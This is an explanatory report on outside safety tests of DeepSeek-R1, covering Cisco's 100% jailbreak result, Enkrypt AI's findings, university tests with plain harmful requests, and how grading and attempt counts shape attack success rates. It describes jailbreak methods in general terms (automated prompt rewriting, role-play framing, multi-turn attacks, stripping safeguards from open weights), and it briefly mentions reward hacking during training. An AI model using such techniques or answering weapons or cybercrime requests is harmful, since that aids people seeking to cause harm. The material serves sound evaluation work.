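# Third-party safety tests of DeepSeek-R1 and its compliance with hazardous requests

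## What DeepSeek-R1 was and what a compliance test measures

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights) and run them outside the company's control. DeepSeek compared it to OpenAI's o1, a hosted model that users could reach only through a company's servers, where the company can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts.

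Within weeks of R1's release, outside testers reported that it answered harmful requests that other leading models refused. Cisco, working with the University of Pennsylvania, reported a 100% success rate in getting R1 to answer. Such results raise the policy question of what hosted models' refusals still achieve if a capable model that rarely refuses is free to download. The answer depends a good deal on which version of R1 a tester used and what the test counted as a success.

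### The model and its versions

R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or piece of a word). This "mixture-of-experts" design reduces computation but not memory use, since a machine must still hold the whole network.

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe R1's training in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from an earlier DeepSeek model and used reinforcement learning. The model repeatedly attempted mathematics and coding problems, and training strengthened whatever led to correct final answers. A later stage added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the team trained a separate scoring model on 106,000 examples of safe and unsafe responses. They used the helpfulness and harmlessness rewards only in the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, and found that longer training on them risked "reward hacking", in which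 a model learns to score well without getting better at the task. R1 therefore had some safety training, though apparently not much.

DeepSeek (2025) announced the model as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Guo and colleagues' published scores support this claim for mathematics and competitive programming, but less well for other tasks.

| Test | What it covers | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
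| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Practical software engineering | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

The o1 figures come from OpenAI's own reports because the DeepSeek team had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so the two columns may reflect somewhat different set-ups. R1 trailed o1 in scientific knowledge and factual recall, as the bottom rows of the table show, and answering a question about a dangerous chemical depends more on these than on skill at competition mathematics.

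Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller "distilled" models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It made them by training existing open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples to imitate R1's reasoning. Performance drops at smaller sizes. On the 2024 AIME problems, DeepSeek reports scores of 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter version, 50.4% for the 8-billion one and 28.9% for the smallest. Although a distilled model carries R1's name, it is a different network with a different training history, so its refusals may come as much from the original Qwen or Llama model as from DeepSeek's training.

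In late May 2025, DeepSeek released an updated version, R1-0528. Caixin Global (2025) reported that it appeared quietly on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 70% to 87.5%. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek's R1 model closes the gap with OpenAI and Google*, DeepSeek kept the architecture and got the improvement from better algorithms and more computing power. Several later safety tests used R1-0528 instead of the original or alongside it, so results for "R1" do not always come from the same weights.

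### Three ways to reach it

Most people used R1 through DeepSeek's own website and app. Developers could also pay $2.19 per million output tokens to call the model from other software through DeepSeek's API. On this service, DeepSeek runs a separate filter that can retract what the model has written. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) describes seeing something similar when the online R1 was asked about Tiananmen Square. It began writing an account of the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed a stock apology.

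Other companies also run R1 on their own servers. GitHub (2025) added R1-0528 to its model catalogue in June 2025, and NVIDIA offers it too (*DeepSeek-R1-0528*). Guo and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys R1 as a service build a filter like DeepSeek's, but the licence is permissive and each host decides whether to do so.

The remaining option is to run the weights on one's own hardware, with no filter between the user and the model. At one byte per parameter, the full R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes, far too much for a consumer laptop, so people with ordinary machines run the distilled versions. Meyer ran the 8-billion-parameter version on a MacBook Pro and found that it would discuss Tiananmen and the repression of the Uyghurs, though it balked at a question about whether Xi Jinping had done anything bad. The comparison is only suggestive, because Meyer changed both the route and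 the model.

Someone who tests R1 through DeepSeek's app is therefore testing the model and the filter together, and will probably understate what a person with the downloaded weights can get. A test of the weights alone would probably overstate what a person can get through the app. DeepSeek can change its service at any time, but a copy of the January 2025 weights will behave next year as it did on the day of release unless its owner alters it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of AI risks by an international group of experts, notes that nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model or make sure that they all receive a safety update.

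### How a compliance test works

A compliance test measures how often a model answers requests that it should refuse. The tester picks a set of harmful requests, sends them to the model, grades each reply and reports the compliance rate. How the tester does each step can affect the result.

Many testers of R1 took their requests from HarmBench, a public collection. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built it by summarising the usage policies of four AI companies and then writing 510 "behaviours" that most people would not want a public model to perform. Of these, 400 are text and the rest involve images. The seven categories are cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. Of the text behaviours, 200 are short, self-contained requests; 100 come with background material, such as a profile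 of a person the model is to mislead; and 100 ask for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics. Because the copyright requests make up a quarter of the text set and are not dangerous in the ordinary sense, an overall HarmBench score is a poor guide to how a model handles weapons questions.

The tester then chooses whether to make the request directly or use a jailbreak, which wraps it in a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals. Testers usually generate jailbreaks automatically. Some methods have another language model rewrite the prompt repeatedly, while others search for strings of characters that make a compliant reply more probable. HarmBench includes direct requests as a baseline because without one, testers can't tell how much of a high score comes from the model and how much from the attack.

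Early tests graded replies by scanning them for stock phrases of refusal, but Mazeika and colleagues found that a grader of this type agreed with human judges only about 70% of the time. They trained a language model to do the grading, and it agreed with human judges 93% of the time. Under their rule, a reply counts as a success, meaning the model failed the safety test, if the model carried out the behaviour or clearly tried to. When the request is for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, even code full of errors counts. They chose this rule to separate a model's safety training from its competence.

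The final step is the arithmetic. Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate for a behaviour as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where y is the behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the prompts written to elicit it, f(xᵢ) is the model's reply to a prompt, and c is the grader, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. This is the share of *prompts* that worked. Cisco used the same name for the share of *behaviours* for which its team found a working jailbreak, and the two can lie far apart. If each attempt at a request has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, the first measure gives 20%. A tester who makes ten attempts per request and counts any success will report about 89%. Neither figure is wrong, but they answer different questions, and a reader who sets one beside the other will go astray.

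### Compliance, capability and uplift

News coverage of such tests tends to conflate four questions: whether a model answers a direct request, whether it answers under a jailbreak, whether the answer is correct, and whether the answer makes the person better able to do the task. The third is about capability, and the fourth is about uplift, meaning what the model adds to the other tools and information available to the person.

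An invented example shows how widely these measures can differ. Suppose a guild of magicians wants AI models never to explain stage tricks, and tests one on 50 famous illusions. When asked directly, the model explains 5 and refuses the rest, a compliance rate of 10%. The testers then present each question as a scene from a play in which a magician tells an apprentice the secret, and reword it until the model answers. It now explains all 50, so the attack success rate is 100%. A working magician reads the explanations and finds that 15 are right and the others are confident but wrong. Finally, the guild gives one group of amateurs a set of library books, and a second group the same books plus the model. The first group works out 40 tricks and the second 41, because the books already covered 14 of the model's 15 correct answers. The uplift is one trick in fifty. A headline reading "AI gives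 away every secret in magic" would reflect only the attack success rate.

HarmBench recognizes part of this problem and aims for requests with which a model could do more harm than a search engine. One of its designers checked this by spending ten minutes on Google with 20 requests sampled from each of several collections. The search could answer half of the sample from AdvBench, an older set, but none of the sample from HarmBench's requests with background material. The experiment was small, but HarmBench's 200 short requests follow the pattern of AdvBench and similar sets, so many of them probably have answers online too. Even for requests that a search engine can't answer, the grader accepts a wrong answer as a success.

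Measuring uplift properly takes a comparison like the one with the two groups of amateurs, which is slow and expensive. A compliance test can be very cheap. Cisco put the cost of its assessment at under $50. This difference probably helps explain why there are so many more figures for compliance than for uplift. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement among experts that the risks of open models should be assessed by comparison. The relevant quantity is "marginal" risk, which is how far a release raises or lowers a risk relative to what closed models and other technologies already make possible.

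### The substitution argument

The tests matter beyond R1 itself because of an argument about hosted models. In outline it runs as follows.

1. Hosted models refuse certain harmful requests, and for the most part their refusals hold.
2. An open-weight model answers those same requests.
3. Its answers are about as good as the ones the hosted models would have given.
4. The people whom hosted models refuse can get hold of the open-weight model and use it.

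Conclusion: refusals on hosted models prevent little harm, and mainly send the people who meant to cause it somewhere else.

A model that fits the last three premises is a refusal-free substitute. OpenAI's policy partly reflects this idea. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how it decides what safeguards a dangerous capability needs, and in an update to the framework, OpenAI wrote that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm.

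A compliance test can check the first two premises if the tester sends the same requests in the same way to both kinds of model. Direct requests are more informative than jailbreaks here. Someone with a jailbreak that works on both R1 and a hosted model doesn't need R1, but if R1 answers a plain question that the hosted model refuses, getting the answer takes no special skill. Jailbreak results are still somewhat relevant, because someone running the weights at home can try thousands of prompts without risking an account ban.

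A compliance test graded by HarmBench's rule does not, by design, measure the quality of the answers. General benchmarks offer indirect evidence of it. A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. But a model can be near the frontier on average and still be well behind it in a specific field such as practical virology.

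Test prompts can't show whether people refused by hosted models could use an open-weight model instead, because that depends on their hardware, skill and motivation. Someone who has the weights may also be able to remove the refusals, and Guo and colleagues concede that further training could undo R1's protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip a model's safeguards, and that highly motivated attackers are the concern. But according to WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), removing safeguards used to take time and deep expertise and has lately become far more accessible. A compliance score for the original weights therefore shows how the model responds without modification, and someone prepared to modify it can expect fewer refusals.

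## The Cisco and University of Pennsylvania test of January 2025

The 100% figure comes from a Cisco blog post published on January 31, 2025, eleven days after R1's release. The testers worked at the University of Pennsylvania and at Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought the year before. They tried to jailbreak R1 and five other models, and they succeeded on every request with R1. Many news stories repeated the number, often without mentioning that the testers had also succeeded on 96% of requests with one of the other models.

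### How the team ran the test

The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. They set each model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0. At that setting a model always picks the most likely next token, so the same prompt should get much the same reply on each run. Software then checked the replies for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks.

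Cisco left out some details needed to interpret the score, including how many attempts the program could make at each request and whether the team accessed R1 through DeepSeek's own filtered service or through a copy of the weights hosted elsewhere. Commenters on the post asked for the full procedure and the size of the R1 model tested. Cisco promised a follow-up on the method.

HarmBench has seven categories, but Cisco wrote that its sample covered six. The missing one is probably copyright, because Dyos (2025), in *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, lists the kinds of harmful answer R1 gave, and the list matches the other six. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench's text set, so a random draw of 50 would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including none. The team therefore most likely removed the copyright requests before drawing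 the sample, in which case requests for material such as song lyrics did not inflate the 100% attack success rate.

### The scores and their margins of error

| Model | Developer | Requests jailbroken (of 50) | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 48 | 96% | 86–100% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
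| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Cisco published the full scores in a chart, and some outlets copied them wrongly. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 64% is the least certain, because it comes from HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing*, which also gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as 26%. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the correct figure for Claude, 36%. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* confirms that Gemini 1.5 Pro was among the six models tested and that every rival except o1 scored between 36% and 96%. TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims* assigns GPT-4o's 86% to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that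 does not exist.

The intervals in the table treat the 50 requests as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones. For R1, the lower end is the success rate p at which 50 successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.929

A model that resisted one such request in fifteen could thus have produced R1's perfect score with a little luck.

Every model apparently received the same 50 requests, so comparing results request by request is more precise than comparing the intervals. R1 complied with all 50, so it differed from another model only on the requests that model resisted. Llama resisted two. If R1 and Llama were equally easy to jailbreak, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, and both would favour the same model half the time (2 × ½²). The test therefore gives no good reason to think R1 was easier to jailbreak than Llama.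 GPT-4o resisted seven, and if it were as easy to jailbreak as R1, the chance of all seven favouring the same model would be about 1.6% (2 × ½⁷). That is fairly good evidence of a real but modest difference. The gaps between R1 and the two models at the bottom of the table, 32 and 37 requests, are far too large to be due to chance.

R1 was one of three models that complied with nearly every request in the test. Another was GPT-4o, a hosted model. This matters for whether someone refused by a hosted model needed R1, a question covered in later sections.

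### The breakdown by type of harm

Cisco also published a table of results by harm category. HackSignal reported that R1 was equally vulnerable in every category while the other models varied, but R1's uniform result follows from its having failed every request. A forum reader who went through the table said that R1, Llama and GPT-4o did equally badly on chemical and biological requests. If so, all three complied with every request of this kind, and the two requests Llama resisted and the seven GPT-4o resisted came from other categories. This is consistent with the published totals.

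Equal scores in the chemical and biological category, however, are weak evidence of how the three models handle serious questions on weapons. Fifty requests over six categories is about eight per category. A model that fails eight out of eight has a 95% interval of 63% to 100% for its failure rate, so the models could differ a good deal on these questions without the test detecting it. HarmBench also puts illegal drugs in the same category as weapons. Mazeika and colleagues use instructions for making cocaine as an example of something a search engine can supply fairly easily, because many academic papers describe the process.

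### How the attack affects the score

Cisco counted a request as jailbroken if any attempt on it worked, so extra attempts raise every model's jailbreak rate towards 100%. If attempts are independent, a model that fails on half of them reaches 99.6% after eight attempts, and one that fails on only a tenth reaches 99.5% after fifty. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests are harder than others, but allowing many attempts still gives models with weak and moderate defences similar rates near 100%. R1, Llama and GPT-4o may have differed more in how hard they were to jailbreak than their rates suggest.

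Cisco did not report a baseline of direct requests, though one would have helped here. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 direct requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, and sampled 50 replies to each at a setting that makes output highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, and the best of them reached 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough, but much of the apparent success of jailbreaks may come from asking many times. Cisco's temperature of 0 rules out luck from repeating an identical prompt, but not from trying many different ones.

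Cisco's later tests show that a model's score can depend heavily on the rules of the attack. In 2026 it tested 15 closed models, first with single prompts and then with attackers who could continue the conversation. Cisco found that the scores of eight models changed by more than 15 percentage points between the two tests. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 18.1% to 73.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 2.7% to 24.7%. The scores of Amazon's three Nova models fell. The ranking of the models also changed, so a table like the one from January 2025 describes how models fared against one attack under one set of rules.

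### What counted as an answer

Cisco counted a request as jailbroken when R1 gave an "affirmative answer". It did not report whether the answers were correct, complete or useful to someone who meant harm. One reader asked under the post whether R1's answers to the illegal questions were right, but the results don't show this.

Other studies suggest that a model may give many affirmative answers but few useful ones. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and graded the replies in three ways. For an attack based on translation, the average success rate was 96.0% when they searched for stock phrases of refusal, but 2.7% when a language model judged how specific and convincing each reply was. They also read 50 of the final replies from one model, which had only translated the request back into English in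 31 of them.

This is an extreme case, and the people who verified Cisco's jailbreaks would presumably have noticed anything so obvious. Smaller gaps appear in tests closer to Cisco's. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes automated attacks on Google's open-weight Gemma models using HarmBench requests. The first generation of Gemma failed to refuse 59.4% of the time, but a grader judged only 21.3% of its replies both compliant and harmful. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), an evaluation of reasoning models, gives R1-0528 a score of 39.6% on 96 jailbreak prompts, using a grader that considers the quality of the answer. Grok-3-mini-beta, a hosted model from the American company xAI, scored 76.0% on the same prompts. The version of R1, the prompts and the grader all differ from Cisco's, so it is unclear which of them lowered the figure from 100%. Still,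 the result is evidence against the idea that R1 fails every test of this kind, or that it is always the worst model tested.

A jailbreak can also make a model's answers less accurate. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training models to refuse questions with known answers on harmless topics such as mathematics, then jailbreaking them. All of the attacks got past the refusals on mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%, depending on the attack. R1's answers in the Cisco test may have lost accuracy too. The loss is probably smaller if a model complies readily, and the university tests in the next section avoid the problem by making harmful requests plainly, without jailbreaks.

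Automatic grading can distort a comparison between models too. Chouldechova and colleagues work through the arithmetic. Suppose a model truly gives way on a share α of requests. If the grader recognises a share t of the real successes and wrongly accepts a share f of the failures, the tester should expect to report

reported rate = t × α + f × (1 − α)

In their example, attacks on two models each succeed half the time, and the grader judges 80% of each model's replies correctly. For one model, it counts 90% of successful attacks as successes (t = 0.9) but also 30% of failed ones (f = 0.3), which gives a reported rate of 60%. For the other, t = 0.76 and f = 0.16, and the reported rate is 46%. The 14-point difference comes entirely from the grader. They also mention a real case in which automatic graders often mistook a safe habit of Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful answer but rarely made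 the same mistake with other models. Cisco's human checks should have reduced such errors, though it published no error rates by model. Scores in the middle of the table are the most exposed to grader error. R1's score is less exposed, because a grader would have had to wrongly record a success every time R1 resisted.

### Did cheap training weaken R1's safety?

To explain the score, Cisco wrote that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation (in which a model checks its own intermediate steps) and distillation.

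The study could not isolate the effect of the training methods because the six models also differed in developer, size, training data, safety work and cost. That would have required two models that differed in little besides those methods. A natural choice was DeepSeek-V3, the earlier model from which DeepSeek built R1, but the study did not include it.

The scores that Cisco did collect fit the explanation poorly. o1-preview, a reasoning model like R1, had the lowest attack success rate in the test, while Llama 3.1 405B, which is not a reasoning model, resisted only two requests. DeepSeek used distillation to make the small models from R1, as Cisco's post explains, so it could hardly have harmed R1. In Cisco's 2026 tests, the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 percentage points lower with its reasoning mode on. This is only weak evidence against the idea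 that reasoning and safety are at odds, because letting a finished model reason for longer is different from training it to reason.

A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek did little safety training, as its brief use of harmlessness rewards suggests. A commenter on Cisco's post made this objection, arguing that "compromised" implied damage when DeepSeek may simply have made little effort. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study of how R1 reasons, calls R1's harmful answers unsurprising because the model "has not undergone extensive safety training".

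The same study found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3. This is much closer to the comparison that Cisco lacked, and it suggests that the model lost some of its caution between V3 and R1. It does not show whether training for reasoning weakened the refusals or whether DeepSeek did too little afterwards to restore them. Techzine went beyond the evidence when it reported that, according to the researchers, these methods had undermined V3's safeguards, because Cisco's post contains no measurement of those safeguards.

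### Cisco's interest and the press coverage

Cisco sells protection against the weakness it reported. Its post says that the findings reaffirm the importance of "third-party guardrails", meaning filters that a company buys from an outside supplier and places around a model. It also says that the testing method resembles the one in AI Defense, a Cisco product. This commercial interest doesn't cast doubt on the count of 50 out of 50, and the same researchers published the scores that put R1's in perspective. The interest shows more in the framing, where Cisco wrote that R1 "contrasts starkly" with other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance", though for Llama that meant resisting two requests out of 50.

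Much of the coverage followed this framing. Dyos, writing in *Fortune*, compared R1 only with o1-preview, the model whose result differed most from R1's. Dyos also described the test as 50 common jailbreak prompts, but the 50 items were harmful requests for which a program then had to find jailbreaks. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* called R1 the least secure mainstream model to face this type of test so far. Techzine contrasted R1 with the "robust" guardrails of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, though that word overstates the strength of GPT-4o's guardrails.

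Some outlets read the chart more closely. Tangermann pointed out in *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* that Llama had done almost as badly, and CX Today noted that R1 was not much worse than Llama or GPT-4o. Several of Cisco's readers made the same complaint in the comments.

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) soon cited the figure in its introduction as the result of an "in-depth study" that had "comprehensively tested" R1. Those descriptions are too strong for a test that used 50 requests and less than $50 of computing, especially since the paper leaves out the other models' scores.

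### Enkrypt AI's report

Enkrypt AI, a Boston company that sells AI security testing, published its own assessment of R1 in the same weeks. Its *DeepSeek Safety Report* (2025) compares R1 with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, on bias, toxic language, harmful content, insecure code and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The company used its automated testing product, which generates test prompts and includes jailbreak attempts. The report's best-known finding is that R1 was 11 times more likely than o1 to produce harmful output.

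Computer Weekly's *DeepSeek-R1 more readily generates dangerous content than other large language models* gives the R1 rates behind the multiples, which makes the multiples easier to judge. Dividing each R1 rate by its multiple gives a rough rate for the rival.

| What Enkrypt tested | R1's rate | Rival | Multiple | Rival's implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 45% | o1 | 11 | about 4% |
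| Insecure or malicious code | 78% | o1 | 4 | about 20% |
| Biased output | 83% | Claude 3 Opus | 3 | about 28% |
| Toxic language | 6.68% | GPT-4o | 4 | about 1.7% |

"Eleven times" therefore means that roughly 45 in 100 prompts succeeded against R1, compared with four in 100 against o1. The gap is large and in the same direction as Cisco's, but the multiple is sensitive to small changes in o1's low rate. If o1 had produced harmful output on 6% of the prompts, the multiple would have been seven and a half. R1's 45% rate is also less than half of what Cisco reported, presumably because the two companies used different prompts and attacks.

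The model R1 is compared with changes from row to row in Enkrypt's summary, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Enkrypt states that R1 was similar to GPT-4o and o1 on bias, but the summary lists only the comparison with Claude 3 Opus, in which R1 was three times worse. For toxic language, the summary compares R1 with GPT-4o. Claude 3 Opus blocked all of the toxic prompts, so a multiple of its failure rate, which was zero, would have been meaningless.

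BGR's *DeepSeek R1 Can Generate More Harmful Content Than Other AI, Study Finds* puts R1's figure for CBRN material, the category that matters most for hazardous requests, at 3.5 times that of both o1 and Claude 3 Opus, but gives no underlying rate. The published example explains how mustard gas reacts with DNA. Enkrypt presented this as a biosecurity threat, but Computer Weekly observed that scientists have known about these reactions for years. The example shows that R1 would discuss the subject, but gives little idea of whether it could help anyone make a weapon.

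Enkrypt's chief executive, Sahil Agarwal, told the press that safeguards "including guardrails and continuous monitoring" were essential for anyone using R1. Enkrypt, like Cisco, had a commercial reason to draw that conclusion.

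## University tests that put harmful requests plainly

In the months after R1's release, several research groups, most of them at universities, measured how often it complied with harmful requests put plainly, which is how most people ask a model for something. Cisco's 100% figure came instead from a program that kept searching until it found a jailbreak. On 200 plain requests from HarmBench, the collection Cisco had used, R1 gave a harmful answer to 30%. Other groups reported figures from zero to over 90%, depending largely on what they asked, in which language, and what their graders counted as harmful.

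### HarmBench without the jailbreaks

The safety chapter of *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* describes the test closest to Cisco's. The researchers ran the full 671-billion-parameter R1 through Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, so DeepSeek's own filter was not applied. They compared it with DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. They graded the responses with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The study reports only percentages, but these imply the number of requests in each category.

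| Category | Requests | R1 | V3 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 34 | 58.8% | 50.0% | 14.7% | 0% |
| Chemical and biological weapons, drugs | 28 | 46.4% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 3.6% |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 42.5% | 35.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Other illegal activity | 58 | 12.1% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 0% |
| General harm | 21 | 9.5% | 4.8% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Harassment | 19 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
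| All | 200 | 30.0% | 18.0% | 13.5% | 0.5% |

R1 gave harmful answers to most of the misinformation requests and 13 of the 28 on weapons and drugs (46%), but to only one of the 19 on harassment. The weapons and drugs figure is the most worrying, but it is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 66%.

The researchers then showed R1 four sample jailbreaks, had it write new ones, and tried these on all four models. The rate of harmful answers rose to 72.5% for R1, 66.0% for V3, 76.0% for Llama and 73.0% for Gemma. Gemma had given a harmful answer to only one plain request in 200, but with a jailbreak its rate was slightly higher than R1's. Testing only with jailbreaks can therefore miss a large difference between models.

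### The comparison with o3-mini

In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues compared R1 with o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. The team, from Mondragon University and the University of Seville, had early access to it through OpenAI's safety testing programme.

Their prompts came from ASTRAL, a tool they had built earlier. It has a language model write three prompts for every combination of 14 harm categories, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques:

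14 × 6 × 5 × 3 = 1,260 prompts

ASTRAL can also search the web, so many of the November 2024 prompts refer to news of the time, such as the US elections. The team wanted fresh prompts because developers may train their models on well-known test sets. The writing styles include slang, misspellings, technical language and role-play, and the persuasion techniques include citing an expert or a false fact. Some prompts are therefore lightly disguised rather than strictly direct requests. However, the team gave both models the same prompts and did not reword any after a refusal.

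GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, labelled each reply safe, unsafe or unknown. The researchers read every reply labelled unsafe or unknown but not those labelled safe, so they may have missed some harmful ones. They confirmed 151 unsafe replies from R1 (11.98%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.19%).

The model they called R1 was the distilled 70-billion-parameter version, because their server could not run anything larger. The result is therefore weak evidence about the full R1. For o3-mini, OpenAI's API rejected 565 of the prompts (44.8%) as policy violations, apparently before they reached the model, and the team counted these as safe. The test therefore compared R1 without a filter to o3-mini with one. Without the filter, o3-mini might have done worse, though to match R1's total it would have had to give unsafe replies to 136 of the 565 blocked prompts, or 24%.

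The team had earlier run the same prompts on older OpenAI models, before the API blocked prompts in this way. GPT-3.5 flagged 79 replies from GPT-4o and 59 from GPT-4 as unsafe, compared with 161 from the distilled R1 before the human check. On this fairer comparison, the distilled R1 was about twice as likely as GPT-4o to give an unsafe reply.

R1 did worst on financial crime, property crime and theft, followed by violence, terrorism and organised crime, and hate speech. It did best on child abuse, self-harm and sexual content, though it gave at least three unsafe replies in every category. Technical language and role-play drew the most unsafe replies, followed by questions and misspelt prompts. Slang and uncommon dialects together accounted for only 12 of the 151 unsafe replies. The persuasion techniques made little difference.

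Arrieta and colleagues also judged R1's unsafe replies to be more severe than o3-mini's. Many of o3-mini's were borderline, whereas R1's were mostly clear-cut and often very detailed. The researchers acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, but a test of the full model gives it some support. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, took harmful requests that both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely and scored the answers with two reward models, which are trained to predict how helpful people would find a reply. R1's answers scored higher, and the team found them usually more detailed and better structured. Neither study had experts check whether the details were correct.

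### A harm rate of zero in Chinese

*Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, from the telecoms company China Unicom, has very different results. It reports that the full R1 gave harmful answers to 0% of the questions it should have refused, and V3 to 0.43%.

The questions were unlike HarmBench's. They came from *CHiSafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), which is built around a Chinese government standard for generative AI. The part that tests refusals covers only discrimination and "violation of values", a heading that includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. It has no category for chemical weapons, drugs or hacking. About a fifth of the questions continue an earlier conversation. One published example, which a model could answer without harming anyone, asks why people in the western region are poor.

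Another language model, Qwen-72B, classifies each reply as a risky answer, a harmless answer, a direct refusal, or a refusal with responsible guidance. Only risky answers count towards the harm rate. The published percentages are consistent with 463 questions, of which R1 refused 313 and answered 150 in ways the grader considered harmless. A grader that checked only whether R1 had complied could have reported a harm rate as high as 32% for the same replies. R1 refused 94% of the questions on values but only 32% of those on discrimination.

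R1's harm rate of zero also looks doubtful. The paper's examples of bad replies include one in which R1 explains how to bring about age discrimination through culture, and the grader must have passed this reply as harmless for the rate to be zero. The measure also barely distinguishes the models, since none of the 12 other Chinese models in the comparison had a harm rate above 2%, and R1 and V3 differ by two replies.

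The use of Chinese probably lowered R1's rate as well. In *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 questions based on the same government standard and put them to the full R1 in Chinese and English. R1's replies were unsafe 15–28% of the time in Chinese and 54–69% in English, depending on the category. V3's rates differed much less, at 4–14% in Chinese and 9–21% in English. Ying, Zheng and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek's language models have "robust safety boundaries" against direct harmful queries, which is hard to reconcile with R1's results in English.

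It is unclear why R1 in particular is so much more cautious in Chinese. DeepSeek may have concentrated its safety training on Chinese and on the topics that Chinese rules cover. *Thoughtology* found that R1 often skipped its reasoning when answering questions about cultural values in Chinese, so the model may also have stock replies for some sensitive subjects.

### Why the rates differ

Two further sets of results help explain the spread. *FlagEval Findings Report* used 120 requests in six of HarmBench's categories. The requests were newly written, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. Zhou and colleagues used 377 requests for help with cyberattacks and the 5,694 prompts in AIR-Bench, which are based on government regulations and company policies.

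| Test | Requests | Language | Version of R1 | Access | Grader | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* | 463 on discrimination and values | Chinese | Full | Not stated | Qwen-72B | 0% (32% not refused) |
| Arrieta and colleagues | 1,260 in varied styles | English | Distilled 70B | Own server | GPT-3.5, then people | 12% |
| Ying and colleagues | 3,100 based on a Chinese standard | Chinese | Full | Not stated | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B | 15–28% |
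| *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* | 200 from HarmBench | English | Full | Together AI | Llama Guard | 30% |
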